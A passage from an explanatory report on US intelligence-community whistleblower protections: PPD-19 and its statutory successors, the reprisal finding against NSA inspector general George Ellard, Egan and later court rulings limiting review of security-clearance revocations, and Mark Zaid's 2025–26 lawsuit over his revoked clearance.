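These findings count heavily against Crane's claim that colleagues destroyed evidence to harm Drake, but they bear less on whether someone in the office gave Drake's name to prosecutors. Government Executive reports no separate finding on that allegation, so it remains neither proved nor clearly refuted. Drake's reprisal claim had gone to the same office that Crane accused of exposing him.

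### What the rules since 2012 would change

When the Pentagon's IG reviewed the loss of Drake's clearance, no rule specifically banned that kind of reprisal, so the office relied on its general power to investigate abuses of authority. PPD-19 and later statutes now explicitly forbid such reprisals. Today, Drake could also take the refusal to examine 2004 and 2005 to an external review panel, like the one that later ruled against the NSA's inspector general.

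The four complainants would gain less. Roark worked for Congress, so section 3234 would not cover her. The three engineers had left the NSA, so they had no jobs there to lose, although the section would now protect them if they went to work for an intelligence contractor. As former employees, the engineers could now report an urgent concern. If an IG accepted Trailblazer as one, the complaint could reach the intelligence committees within weeks, but the committees would receive an allegation without the about 14 months of auditing that made the 2004 report persuasive.

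None of these rules would have stopped the searches, because the bans on reprisal cover decisions about jobs, contracts and clearances, not FBI searches.

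## Presidential Policy Directive 19 and the reprisal finding against the NSA's inspector general

An employee who claims reprisal under PPD-19 may get a hearing from an external review panel of three inspectors general, which can recommend a remedy but not order one. In May 2016, the first panel found that George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general, had retaliated against an employee. The Pentagon later rejected the finding, and Ellard kept a job at the NSA.

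### What the directive forbids

According to Aftergood's *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* (2012), Obama issued the directive because Congress had failed to extend the 1989 Act to intelligence staff. Advocacy groups welcomed it cautiously. The Government Accountability Project warned that employees could not enforce their new rights until agencies wrote rules for handling claims. The administration did not officially publish the directive for several months, as POGO's *Does New Policy Protect Intelligence Whistleblowers* points out, so the employees it covered could not easily read it at first.

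Section A of the directive, the White House's *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012), covers personnel decisions in the intelligence agencies other than the FBI. Officials may not take, recommend, approve or threaten a harmful decision because an employee made a protected disclosure. They also may not withhold a favorable one, so refusing to promote a whistleblower can be a reprisal, just as a demotion can. The decisions covered include appointments, pay and orders for psychiatric testing. The section excludes jobs that the agency head had already designated as policymaking, and anything that happened before Obama signed the directive.

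Section B forbids reprisal through security clearances and applies to every executive agency, because many people outside the intelligence agencies also hold clearances. The directive defines eligibility for classified information to include the decision that a person needs to know it. Under this definition, denying an employee access to a single secret program could be a forbidden reprisal, although the Pentagon's IG took a narrower view in the UFO complainant's case.

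Reviews of personnel decisions must resemble the civil-service process as closely as possible, while reviews of clearance decisions must fit into the existing clearance appeals system. This difference between the two sections later affected how much an agency has to prove.

Section C created the external review panel. The directive states that it creates no right enforceable in court. Any later president can revoke it, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections* (2014).

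### How Congress wrote the directive into law

In July 2014, Congress put the two bans into separate statutes. Section 3234 of title 50 covers personnel decisions. Section 3341(j) covers clearances and, unlike section 3234, also protects FBI staff. According to DeVine, section 3341(b)(7) calls for procedures that let employees keep their government employment, where practicable, while they appeal the loss of a clearance. Otherwise, an agency could dismiss someone for lacking a clearance before anyone had examined why they lost it.

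Contractors' employees gained protection from reprisal later than government employees did. Edward Snowden, who worked at the NSA for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and gave classified documents to journalists in 2013, said that official channels offered no protection to someone in his position. The directive does not mention contractors. In 2014, the DNI's rules for carrying it out protected the security clearances of contractors' employees but not their jobs. Congress added statutory protection for both in January 2018.

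The 2018 law bars a contractor from punishing a whistleblower at an agency official's request, unless the official has the authority to give an order that leaves the contractor no choice and gives one. Until 2022, that exception left a large gap, because the ban on reprisals against contractors' employees applied only to the contractors' own managers. It now applies to agency officials as well, so an official can break the law by ordering a contractor to remove a whistleblower.

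The statutory version of the external panel is section 3236 of title 50. DeVine dates it to the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2022, but according to the U.S. Code, Congress added it on December 20, 2019.

DeVine describes these laws as codifying the directive, but Congress changed several of its terms:

| Subject | PPD-19 in 2012 | The statutes now |
|---|---|---|
| Reports made straight to the intelligence committees | Protected only under the urgent-concern procedure | Protected since 2014 |
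| Threats of a harmful personnel decision | Forbidden | Forbidden since 2022 |
| Orders for psychiatric testing | Listed as a personnel decision | Not listed, though an order might count as a significant change in working conditions |
| Contractors' employees | Not mentioned | Protected since 2018 |
| Time for an external panel to finish | 180 days | 270 days |
| IGs who may join the ICIG on a panel | Those of seven departments and agencies | Those of 11, including the NSA and three other Defense Department intelligence agencies |

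Congress also made dismissals under most of the summary powers easier to exempt from review. Under the directive, these dismissals escaped review only if the official who held the power personally decided that ordinary procedures would be incompatible with national security, and promptly told the agency's IG. Under the 2014 law, the agency need only judge that the dismissal is in the interest of the United States and notify the intelligence committees, so Congress learns of more cases.

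If a president revoked PPD-19 today, the bans and the panel would remain. The agencies' own reviews would be less secure, because section 3234 leaves it to the President to provide for enforcement.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a CIA analyst tells the agency's IG that a contractor is billing for translators it never hired. Her division chief finds out. Three months later, on his recommendation, the CIA revokes her clearance because she once took a government laptop abroad without permission.

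She has 90 days to appeal. Under a 2022 change, the agency can excuse a late appeal if she has substantial credible evidence of why she missed the deadline and why enforcing it would be unfair. The CIA's IG first checks that she made a protected disclosure. She did, even if the translators turn out to exist, because she reported to a permitted recipient and reasonably believed that the contractor was breaking the law.

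The analyst then has to show that her report contributed to the decision, even if it was not the main reason. Her chief knew about the report and acted within three months, which is usually enough to support an inference that it contributed. If he had not known, her claim would probably fail, as Drake's did.

The CIA answers that it would have revoked her clearance anyway. Its records show that ten other employees took devices abroad without permission in the past five years, and six lost their clearances. None of the ten had reported wrongdoing. The IG accepts this defense, and the CIA rejects her appeal.

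She can now ask the ICIG for an external panel. In a clearance case, section 3236 requires that she first receive a decision on her appeal, so an agency could keep her from the panel by leaving the appeal undecided. The ICIG may refuse the request. The statute sets no deadline for deciding whether to convene a panel and does not require the ICIG to explain the decision.

In this case, the ICIG agrees and selects two other inspectors general, neither from the CIA. According to POGO's *NSA Watchdog Removed for Whistleblower Retaliation*, a panel can approve the earlier findings, send the case back for more investigation or conduct its own inquiry. It can also decide on the files alone. The 270 days start when the ICIG convenes the panel, so her wait for the ICIG's answer does not count.

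The panel decides that the CIA retaliated against the analyst and recommends that it reconsider her clearance. The CIA's director must give the recommendation "full consideration" and report back within 90 days on what he has done. If he does not reply, the DNI must notify the President. But if he replies that he has considered the recommendation and will do nothing, he has met the requirement, and she cannot appeal further.

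### How much the agency has to prove

The analyst's case depends on what might have happened if she had never complained. In a clearance case, the agency only has to show that its account of this is more likely true than not (a "preponderance of the evidence"). The 1989 Act requires "clear and convincing" evidence, which leaves little room for serious doubt.

The laptop case has a different outcome under each. Six of the ten comparable employees lost their clearances, so the CIA can argue that she more likely than not would have lost hers. The CIA wins if the investigators find no better evidence on either side.

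Suppose a civil servant at the Department of Agriculture reports a contractor's false bills, and three months later his supervisor has him fired for taking a laptop abroad. The department dismissed six of the ten other employees who had done the same. On those figures, he would probably have been fired even if he had not reported the bills, but the department kept the other four and cannot explain why it would not have kept him too. Its evidence is therefore unlikely to be clear and convincing, so the Merit Systems Protection Board could order the department to take him back.

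A real investigator would consider more than a ratio, including how serious each violation was and how strongly the chief wanted the whistleblower gone. Because the agency holds most of that evidence, lowering the standard of proof it must meet shifts much of the disadvantage of missing records and vague explanations from the agency to the employee.

Section 3341(j) also favors the agency by requiring great deference to its assessment of the threat to national security. The reason is that officials are supposed to refuse a clearance when they have real doubts about someone, and a strict standard could force them to trust a person they consider dangerous because they could not prove the danger. But the official who assesses the threat may be the one accused of reprisal, which weakens the argument for deference.

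The standard for other intelligence personnel decisions is less certain. DeVine writes that an agency can defeat either kind of claim by a preponderance of the evidence, but he cites section 3341(j)(4)(C), which is about clearances. Section 3234 does not state a burden of proof, but its enforcement clause requires the President to follow the civil-service procedures as far as possible, which supports using the "clear and convincing" standard. The Pentagon's IG applied that standard to the UFO complainant even though he had lost a clearance, so practice does not always follow the statutes.

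If the higher standard does apply to personnel decisions, a manager who wants to get rid of a whistleblower has a reason to challenge the whistleblower's security clearance instead. The employee may lose the job either way, but a clearance decision would be easier for the agency to defend.

### Remedies

Remedies are meant to return employees, as nearly as practicable and reasonable, to the position they would have held without the reprisal. Under PPD-19, an IG can recommend reinstatement, reassignment, back pay, travel expenses, legal fees and compensatory damages. The directive sets no cap on damages but allows each remedy only "to the extent authorized by law". When Congress wrote the clearance protections into statute in 2014, it capped compensatory damages at $300,000. The cap does not apply to back pay or legal fees, but a specialist who can no longer work in a classified field may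 lose far more than $300,000 in future earnings.

When an agency revokes an employee's clearance, the panel can recommend only that the agency reconsider the employee's eligibility, consistent with national security. The agency could follow that recommendation and still reach the same decision.

The civil servant in the example could appeal an unfavorable board ruling to a federal court, but the analyst could not. According to DeVine, the 2014 clearance provisions allow neither judicial review nor a private lawsuit, and in *Egan* the Supreme Court had already kept the board out of clearance decisions.

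### The finding against George Ellard

Ellard was the NSA's inspector general for nine years. In 2014, at a Georgetown University event, he criticized Snowden for going to the press, saying "Snowden could have come to me." He said NSA employees made about 1,000 reports a year to the agency's hotline and that his office had "surprising success" in resolving complaints.

By the end of 2016, POGO had reported that an external panel found Ellard responsible for a reprisal. The Associated Press confirmed the story, according to Just Security's *New Case Proves Intelligence Community Whistleblowers Have Protections*. The panel's report is not public. Ellard's lawyer, Terrence O'Donnell, said in a statement that Ellard was accused of refusing to select an NSA employee for a vacancy in his office's investigations division.

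Because the NSA's IG was the accused, the Pentagon's IG investigated and could not substantiate the claim. The employee then appealed to the ICIG, Charles McCullough, whose office had received about 18 such appeals by late 2016. He agreed to convene a panel, the first under PPD-19.

McCullough would ordinarily have chaired the panel, but he stepped aside because he had once been chief of investigations in Ellard's office. Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's IG, took his place and chose the IGs of the CIA and the Treasury to join him. The directive had no rule for this situation, but Section 3236 now requires an ICIG who steps aside to name another inspector general as chair and notify the intelligence committees.

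The panel did its own investigation, which included interviewing witnesses. It took about eight months, longer than the 180 days the directive allowed, and in May 2016 the panel reversed the Pentagon IG's conclusion.

The NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, then had to consider a remedy for the employee and discipline for Ellard. POGO reports that Rogers promptly proposed to dismiss Ellard, who went on administrative leave and appealed to Defense Secretary Ash Carter. According to Government Executive's *Why the NSA Inspector General Lost His Job (and Wants It Back)* (2016), the employee later said that the NSA was working on "the action needed to make me whole" and credited PPD-19 and the ICIG's office with much of the success.

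Accounts differ on whether the panel recommended firing Ellard. The Libertarian Institute's *The Curious Case Of Ex-NSA Inspector General George Ellard* (2017), which the Cato Institute published first, says it did. POGO mentions no such recommendation and says Rogers proposed the firing. The directive supports POGO's version, since it lets a panel recommend a remedy for the employee but does not mention punishing the official responsible. The panel could still have gone beyond its written powers.

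### How the Pentagon disposed of the case

Carter left office in January 2017 without deciding the appeal. On July 21, the Pentagon said that Ellard continued to work for the NSA after "thorough adjudication procedures." He was teaching at the National War College, a post that O'Donnell said Ellard had held since before the panel's review.

According to O'Donnell, the office of an assistant secretary of defense had examined the allegation and rejected it. The office concluded in a memo that Ellard had played no part in the decision not to select the employee. It described the panel's evidence of a retaliatory motive as "so circumstantial and speculative that it lacks probity". It also praised Ellard's more than 21 years of public service and his excellent performance ratings.

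Neither the memo nor the panel's report is public, and the only known passages of the memo are those O'Donnell chose to quote. If Ellard took no part in the decision, that is a good defense, although the directive also covers an official who recommends a decision or directs others to make it. The objection that the evidence is circumstantial is less persuasive. Few officials write down that they are punishing a whistleblower, so most reprisal findings depend on inferences from what a manager knew and when they acted. Good ratings might justify a lighter penalty, but they don't explain why the employee was passed over for this job.

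The Pentagon had a fair reason to review the case again before punishing Ellard. PPD-19 is designed to help the employee, and it gives the accused official no hearing before the panel. Someone who may lose a job over a finding should have a chance to answer it. But both reviews that cleared Ellard, including this one, were internal to the Defense Department, and the only outside review went against him.

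In response to the panel's finding, the NSA's director acted against a senior official, and the agency began to discuss a remedy with the employee. Neither POGO nor the Libertarian Institute could establish what the employee received, or whether the Pentagon's later decision affected it. In principle, an agency could compensate an employee for a reprisal while its parent department maintained that the accused official had not retaliated.

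POGO argued that the finding seriously undermined Ellard's claim that Snowden could have come to him. A dispute about one appointment is limited evidence of how Ellard would have treated a complaint about mass surveillance. A simpler problem with his claim is that in 2013 no statute specifically protected a contractor's employee like Snowden from losing his job for reporting to an intelligence IG. Still, an NSA employee who read about the case in 2017 would have had good reason to worry, because even a unanimous finding by outside IGs would not have bound the Pentagon.

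The Libertarian Institute article suggests letting the Office of Special Counsel investigate such cases and issue final judgments. The accused official's own department would then no longer make the final decision, but an outside office would need access to the secret programs involved, which the agencies would probably resist.

### Complaints against inspectors general

An external panel examines whether an employee faced reprisal. A separate body, the Integrity Committee of the joint council of inspectors general (IGs), investigates noncriminal misconduct by IGs and their senior staff. The committee consists mostly of IGs, with one member from the FBI and one from the Office of Government Ethics. It sends its findings to whoever appointed the accused official, and that person decides what to do.

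The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, released a review of the committee's work on June 15, 2026. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) covers October 2020 to March 2025, when the committee received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations.

A low rate of investigation does not prove that the committee ignores serious complaints, since many complaints may be frivolous or concern people outside its remit. One program manager decides which complaints are frivolous. The committee's written standards require a lawyer to check those decisions, but its chair dropped the check in January 2021 without documenting the change. A mistake by the manager could therefore end a valid complaint without anyone else reviewing it.

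GAO estimates that only 24 percent of the cases the committee opened met all the time limits for opening and review. By law, the committee's chair should finish an investigation within 150 days, but five completed investigations that GAO examined closely took between 427 and 1,246 days. GAO chose the five by judgment, so they may not be typical, although they make up a third of all completed investigations.

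The committee has only a few staff of its own and relies on other agencies' IG offices to investigate. Officials told GAO that they struggled to find offices that would volunteer people and treat the work as a priority. The offices that did help failed to send 37 of the 90 monthly progress reports they owed on the five cases. The files also contained no record of anyone checking whether the investigators were independent, which matters because IGs across the government know and work with one another, as McCullough's history with Ellard shows.

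In four of the five cases, the committee's final report differed from the investigators' conclusions. In one, the investigators found that an official had more likely than not abused their authority, but the committee disagreed without saying why. In another, the investigators concluded that an official had lacked candor, but the committee attributed this to the four years between the events and the investigation. That explanation is plausible, and it also shows how delay can help the accused.

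For most federal employees, the main route for a reprisal complaint against an IG is the Office of Special Counsel, not the committee. The office screens incoming cases and takes those that involve prohibited personnel practices. It has no such authority over the NSA or the CIA, so an employee of an intelligence agency's IG would still depend on PPD-19 for a remedy.

GAO made eight recommendations, including a second check on complaints marked as frivolous and fuller explanations when the committee disagrees with its investigators. The joint council accepted all eight, but none directly addresses the 150-day limit or the shortage of offices willing to investigate another IG.

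## Department of the Navy v. Egan and revoked security clearances

Federal employees who lose their jobs can usually ask someone outside the agency to decide whether the reason was lawful, but this review usually does not cover the loss of a security clearance, even when that loss leads to the dismissal. The rule comes from Department of the Navy v. Egan, a 1988 Supreme Court decision about a laborer at a Navy submarine base who was not a whistleblower. Lower courts have since applied it to claims of discrimination, retaliation and violated constitutional rights. In December 2025, a federal judge found an exception for Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, because the government had revoked his clearance without reviewing his case. The government has appealed.

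### Thomas Egan's job

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned Thomas Egan, a new civilian employee at a base in Bremerton, Washington, where the Navy refits Trident nuclear submarines. He needed a security clearance because he would go inside the submarines and know when they arrived and left. The Navy's investigation found incidents involving firearms, alcohol and violence.

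The Navy told Egan that it intended to deny his clearance and gave its reasons. He answered that he had paid his debt to society for his convictions and that alcohol had not been a problem for three years. He said he had left convictions more than seven years old off his employment form because he did not think it asked for them. He also sent favorable material from his supervisors. The Navy denied the clearance anyway and then removed him from his job for not having one.

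Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals against dismissal. The board's presiding official ruled for him, finding that the Navy had not shown its clearance decision to be reasonable. The full board reversed, holding that it could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one and whether it had followed fair procedures, but not whether the Navy's reasons were good. A federal appeals court disagreed with the board, and the Navy took the case to the Supreme Court.

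Nobody in the case alleged reprisal. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Transcript of Proceedings* (1987), the government's lawyer, Louis Cohen, told the justices that Egan had not challenged any fact in the Navy's statement of reasons or complained about its procedures. Egan disputed only the Navy's judgment that it could not trust him on a submarine.

### The decision and the dissent

The Court held that the civil-service statute did not let the board review the substance of a clearance decision when an employee appealed a dismissal. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the Court, called the question "narrow".

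Blackmun reasoned that the Constitution gives the President authority to control access to national security information and to decide who is trustworthy enough to see it. Nobody has a right to a clearance, which an agency may grant only when doing so is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". An official must also predict whether a person might someday reveal secrets, perhaps under pressure, and the Court thought that an outside body without the relevant expertise could not reasonably second-guess that prediction.

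The opinion left room for Congress to legislate. Blackmun wrote that courts have been reluctant to intrude on the executive in military and national security affairs unless Congress "specifically has provided otherwise". Congress had not done so in the civil-service statute.

Three justices dissented in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. Justice Byron White accepted that the government has a compelling interest in protecting secrets, but saw no need to "rewrite the civil service statutes in the name of national security". Section 7532 of title 5 already provided a separate procedure for security cases. Under it, an agency head could suspend an employee without pay, give reasons as specific as security allowed, hold a hearing inside the agency and then dismiss the employee with no appeal to the board.

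At the argument, Cohen agreed that section 7532 would protect the government's secrets. He objected that the Secretary of the Navy would have had to rule personally on a laborer's job, and that Egan would have lost his pay immediately and lost the board's check on the Navy's procedures. Those objections are fair in Egan's case, but for a whistleblower, a personal decision by the agency head might be a safeguard, because a hostile supervisor and a security office could not end a career by themselves.

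The Court soon made section 7532 even less important. In a case about an NSA technician, White himself wrote the unanimous opinion, which held that an agency could remove someone on security grounds through its ordinary procedures for revoking clearances and dismissing staff.

### How a clearance decision defeats a reprisal claim

Suppose a civilian engineer at a Navy shipyard discovers that a contractor has faked tests on submarine welds. The ordinary civil-service law protects him, so he could normally take a reprisal case to the board and then to a federal court. His case could go as follows:

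1. He reports the faked tests to an inspector general, who is a permitted recipient.
2. His supervisor, who is angry about the report, tells the security office that he has been careless with classified drawings.
3. The security office gives him notice and a chance to reply, and then revokes his clearance.
4. The shipyard dismisses him because his job requires a clearance.
5. He appeals to the board, which confirms that the job required a clearance, that the Navy revoked it and that the Navy followed its procedures. The board upholds the dismissal without asking whether his report had anything to do with it.

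If the supervisor had fired the employee for carelessness, the Navy would have had to prove that he was careless. If he then showed that his report had contributed to the dismissal, the Navy would also have had to prove that it would have fired him anyway. The board could have examined the supervisor's motive in that case, but it cannot do so when the dismissal rests on a revoked clearance, even if the motive is the same.

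The engineer can still complain to an inspector general under Presidential Policy Directive 19, but that process ends only in a recommendation. He would have even less recourse at the board if the Navy kept him on in a lesser job. Cohen told the justices that an employee who is denied a promotion or transferred for lack of a clearance cannot appeal to the board, because the board has no dismissal to review.

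Intelligence staff can sometimes win procedural protections when an agency dismisses them directly. In July 2026, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, ruled on an attempt by the CIA and ODNI to dismiss officers who had been temporarily assigned to diversity programs. It held that the agencies had to follow their own rules, which gave the officers a chance at reassignment and an appeal. Law&Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* reports that the court called the agencies' argument that their directors have broad discretion to dismiss people "beside the point". Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row* reports that the government has since asked the full court to review the split decision. The officers claimed a right only to the procedure, not to their jobs. If the agencies had revoked their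 clearances after individual reviews, the government could have cited *Egan* to oppose any examination of the reasons.

### How lower courts extended the rule

*Egan* concerned one board's powers under one statute. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, extended it to lawsuits in *Ryan v. Reno* (1999). The plaintiffs claimed that the Justice Department discriminated by national origin when it denied them clearances for having lived abroad for long periods. The court held that it could not decide the claim without reviewing the merits of the clearance decisions. Ten years later, it applied the same reasoning to claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions. The Fourth Circuit also followed *Egan* in *Campbell v. McCarthy* (2020), a suit against the Army.

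The Fifth Circuit went further, applying *Egan* to a suit against a private contractor, Raytheon, with Judge Stephen Higginson dissenting. A contractor has none of the President's constitutional authority, so the extension is less obvious than it is for a federal agency. The rationale is that the government still makes the clearance decision, and a court might have to question that decision to find the contractor liable. A statute otherwise lets employees of defense contractors take reprisal claims to federal district court, but a contractor may be able to block such a claim by pointing to a clearance decision.

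The D.C. Circuit considered constitutional claims in *Lee v. Garland* (2024). Jason Lee, a Chinese American FBI intelligence officer, failed polygraph examinations in 2013 and 2014, and the FBI revoked his clearance. Before a third examination, in 2018, he admitted that he had been a source for news articles criticizing how the FBI used polygraphs. He refused to answer more questions about what he had told reporters, and the examination ended. A Justice Department committee upheld the revocation, and the FBI fired him. He sued, alleging discrimination and retaliation for protected speech.

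Judge Gregory Katsas (2024), in *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*, wrote that the court could not hear any of Lee's challenge. He acknowledged that the constitutional question was difficult and the court had avoided it several times before. He concluded that, where Congress has not restricted the President's power over clearances, a challenge to a particular decision is a "political question", one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. A court would have to ask what had motivated the decision and whether the government's interest was strong enough, and Katsas thought it could not answer without judging for itself whether to trust Lee with secrets.

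Courts do not fully agree on whether *Egan* limits their jurisdiction. In April 2026, the Seventh Circuit rejected a suit by a former Department of Homeland Security employee who said that his clearance had stalled in retaliation for complaints of disability discrimination. But it called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit", according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026), and said the trial court was wrong to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. The distinction did not help this employee, but it could help another if the government forgot to raise *Egan*. Judges must enforce limits on their jurisdiction even when no party mentions them, but can usually disregard other defenses that a party fails to raise.

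### What courts can still review

The D.C. Circuit has also allowed some cases involving clearances to proceed. In *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg* (1993), employees objected to questions about drug use and mental health on a clearance form. The court agreed to consider whether the questions were constitutional because it could do so without deciding whether anyone deserved a clearance. The employees then lost on the merits.

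*Rattigan v. Holder* (2012) is more useful to people who suspect a colleague of using the clearance system against them. The court held that *Egan* protects decisions by trained security staff, but not every act by other employees who report concerns to them. An employee can therefore sue over a knowingly false report. In the shipyard example, this would help the engineer if the supervisor had invented the carelessness, but not if the engineer had really left a drawing on his desk once and the supervisor reported it out of spite.

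Rattigan sued under Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, which also lets employees sue over retaliation for complaining of discrimination. An intelligence employee with a reprisal claim under section 3234 has no comparable right to sue, so proving that a supervisor lied might persuade an inspector general but would not by itself get the case before a judge.

*Webster v. Doe*, which the Supreme Court decided a few months after *Egan*, favors judicial review. The CIA's director had used a special statutory power to dismiss an employee. The Court held that the employee could still bring constitutional claims, because denying him any court at all would raise a "serious constitutional question". Katsas distinguished *Webster* on the ground that Congress had given the director that power, whereas clearances fall under the President's own constitutional powers.

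That distinction makes constitutional review depend, oddly, on how the CIA dismisses an officer. If the director uses the special power, the officer can ask a judge whether the dismissal violated the Constitution. But *Lee* would keep the judge from considering that question if the agency instead revoked the officer's clearance for the same reason and then dismissed the officer for lacking one.

| What the employee disputes | Can the board or a court consider it? | Main decision |
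|---|---|---|
| Whether the job really required a clearance | Yes, in an appeal against dismissal | *Egan* |
| Whether the agency followed its clearance procedures | Yes, in an appeal against dismissal | *Egan* |
| Whether the agency was right to distrust the employee | No | *Egan* |
| Whether discrimination or retaliation motivated the security office | No | *Ryan*, *Lee* |
| Whether a colleague knowingly gave the security office false information | Yes, if a statute allows the suit | *Rattigan* |
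| Whether a question in the clearance process is constitutional | Yes | *Greenberg* |
| Whether a dismissal under the CIA director's special power was constitutional | Yes | *Webster* |

### The arguments over the rule

The government's best argument is that wrongly granting a clearance is worse than wrongly denying one. Clearance decisions exist to protect information, and Cohen told the justices that the Navy would rather keep some trustworthy people off its submarines than admit one untrustworthy person. If the Navy had to prove its suspicions to the board by a preponderance of the evidence, it would have to admit anyone whose guilt was only 40 percent likely. Reviewers might also need to know the secrets at stake to judge how much harm a person could do with them.

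Cohen's argument from the statute was weaker. A justice asked whether the board could review a finding that an employee lacked the skill for a job, and Cohen said it probably could. He then agreed that the statute's words did not require a different rule for clearances. He relied on the nature of clearance decisions and on the fact that the board's predecessor had not reviewed them.

Louis Fisher, who argued at the 1998 House hearing that Congress shares authority over secrets, has criticized courts for treating *Egan* as a broad ruling on presidential power when it settled how to read a statute. The *Egan* transcript supports his account of what the parties disputed. But Blackmun based much of his reasoning on the President's constitutional role, so the lower courts' broad reading has some basis in the opinion.

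Reprisal claims also concern past conduct, whereas in *Egan* the Navy had to predict how an employee would behave to decide whether it could trust him. Deciding whether a supervisor punished a whistleblower requires establishing what the supervisor knew, when he acted and how he treated others, which judges do routinely in employment cases.

The two questions are hard to separate, however. Lee had failed polygraphs and refused to answer questions. Even if an examiner had been biased, a court would have had to decide whether the FBI would have revoked the clearance anyway, which requires judging how much a failed polygraph matters. Inspectors general already make this kind of judgment in clearance reprisal cases, though they defer heavily to the agency's view of the security threat. Their experience suggests that outsiders with clearances can make these judgments, but it doesn't settle whether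 judges should make them.

### The revocations of 2025 and 2026

Until 2025, most litigation concerned decisions agencies made after reviewing an individual's file. Trump then began revoking clearances by orders that named individuals. On his first day back in office, he revoked the clearances of about 50 former officials, most of them over a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop, and that of John Bolton, his former national security adviser, over Bolton's memoir. In April, he suspended the clearance of Miles Taylor, a former Homeland Security official who had criticized him anonymously in 2018. Vincent (2026), in *Corruption*, a newsletter strongly critical of Trump, describes these orders as turning a judgment about risk into a penalty for past speech.

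On March 22, 2025, Trump ordered every agency to revoke the clearances of another group. It included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton, Liz Cheney and New York Attorney General Letitia James, according to the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). Most were political opponents. Many no longer needed a clearance for their work, but Zaid, who was also on the list, needed one for his.

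Trump also targeted law firms that had investigated him, sued him or hired people who had. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey went to court over the orders against them, which threatened their lawyers' clearances, their access to government buildings and their clients' government contracts. Four district judges struck the orders down, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal* reports.

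Even after these rulings, a watchdog group asked the acting DNI, Bill Pulte, in July 2026 to review and revoke the clearances of people who had worked for Jack Smith, the special counsel who prosecuted Trump, according to Deese (2026) in *ODNI urged to revoke security clearances for ex-Jack Smith team*.

### Mark Zaid's lawsuit

Zaid, who later represented the employee who filed the complaint about Gabbard, had held a clearance for more than 20 years. In 2019 he represented the whistleblower in the Ukraine case. Trump showed Zaid's photograph at a rally that year, called him a "sleazeball" and later said he should be sued, "maybe for treason". In February 2025, Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the January 6 attack on the Capitol. The next month, Gabbard announced that she had revoked his clearance, and Trump's memorandum followed. She later agreed with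 an interviewer that the revocations had been "fun".

The loss of Zaid's clearance also hurt his clients. The government refused to let him see a whistleblower complaint that he had helped a client file. He turned away many potential clients because he could no longer read or discuss the classified material in their cases. Revoking one lawyer's clearance can affect many employees at once, because an employee with a classified complaint needs a lawyer who can read it, and few lawyers have a clearance.

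Zaid sued in May 2025, and Judge Amir Ali ruled for him on December 23 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The government argued that *Egan* and *Lee* kept the court from hearing the case. Ali relied on the distinction in *Greenberg* between ends and means. He reasoned that a court may not decide whether Zaid deserves a clearance, but it may decide whether the government can revoke one without the individual review it gives everyone else. He noted that the government had left *Greenberg* and *Rattigan* out of its main filings. He also quoted the government's own brief in *Egan*, in which it had agreed that the board could check whether an agency followed its procedures.

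The government asked Ali to treat Trump's memorandum as an individual security assessment. He refused because the memorandum did not mention national security. It said only that access for the people on the list was no longer in the "national interest", and the government admitted that no agency had reviewed Zaid's eligibility. Ali found that Zaid's work for whistleblowers and other clients opposed to the government was the "sole reason" for the revocation.

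Ali concluded that Zaid was likely to win on three claims. The first was that the government violated the First Amendment by retaliating against him for representing clients. The second was that it violated due process by taking away his ability to practice in his field while publicly accusing him of having "abused public trust", with no chance to respond. The third was that punishing him for his past clients interfered with other clients' right to choose their lawyer. Ali issued a preliminary injunction, which protects Zaid while the case continues.

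The government restored the clearance. *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that it also told Ali that intelligence agencies might try to revoke the clearance again for new reasons. Ali's reasoning may allow that. If the government's error was skipping the individual review, an agency could conduct one, find something in Zaid's record and argue that *Egan* covers the result.

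For the same reason, the ruling in Zaid's case does little for a typical whistleblower. An agency that wants to punish an analyst will usually open a file, send a notice, invite a reply and list its reasons. Under *Lee*, a court cannot then ask whether those were its real reasons. The exception applies when the government retaliates openly and skips its own procedures, which a cautious agency can easily avoid.

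### The appeal

The D.C. Circuit heard the government's appeals in the Zaid and law-firm cases on May 14, 2026. The government had been ready to drop the law-firm appeals in March but changed its mind. The judges on the panel were Sri Srinivasan and Cornelia Pillard, both appointed by Barack Obama, and Neomi Rao, appointed by Donald Trump.

In its brief, the government relied on the President's constitutional authority and said that courts have no standards for judging such decisions, even when a plaintiff raises a constitutional claim (summarized in Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored*). When Pillard asked about a future Democratic president who revoked the clearance of every lawyer with a Republican client, the government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, agreed that no court could review the revocations (Law&Crime, *Trump DOJ stuns opponent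 with defense of law firm executive orders*). The government gave the same answer about a revocation based on race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*).

Much of the argument in Zaid's case was about whether the court could hear it. Srinivasan asked Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, how it differed from the cases that courts must refuse to hear. Lowell pointed to a "fundamental departure from policy", according to Law&Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*. The President had announced the decision and told the agencies to carry it out, whereas in earlier cases an agency had started a review and reached a decision.

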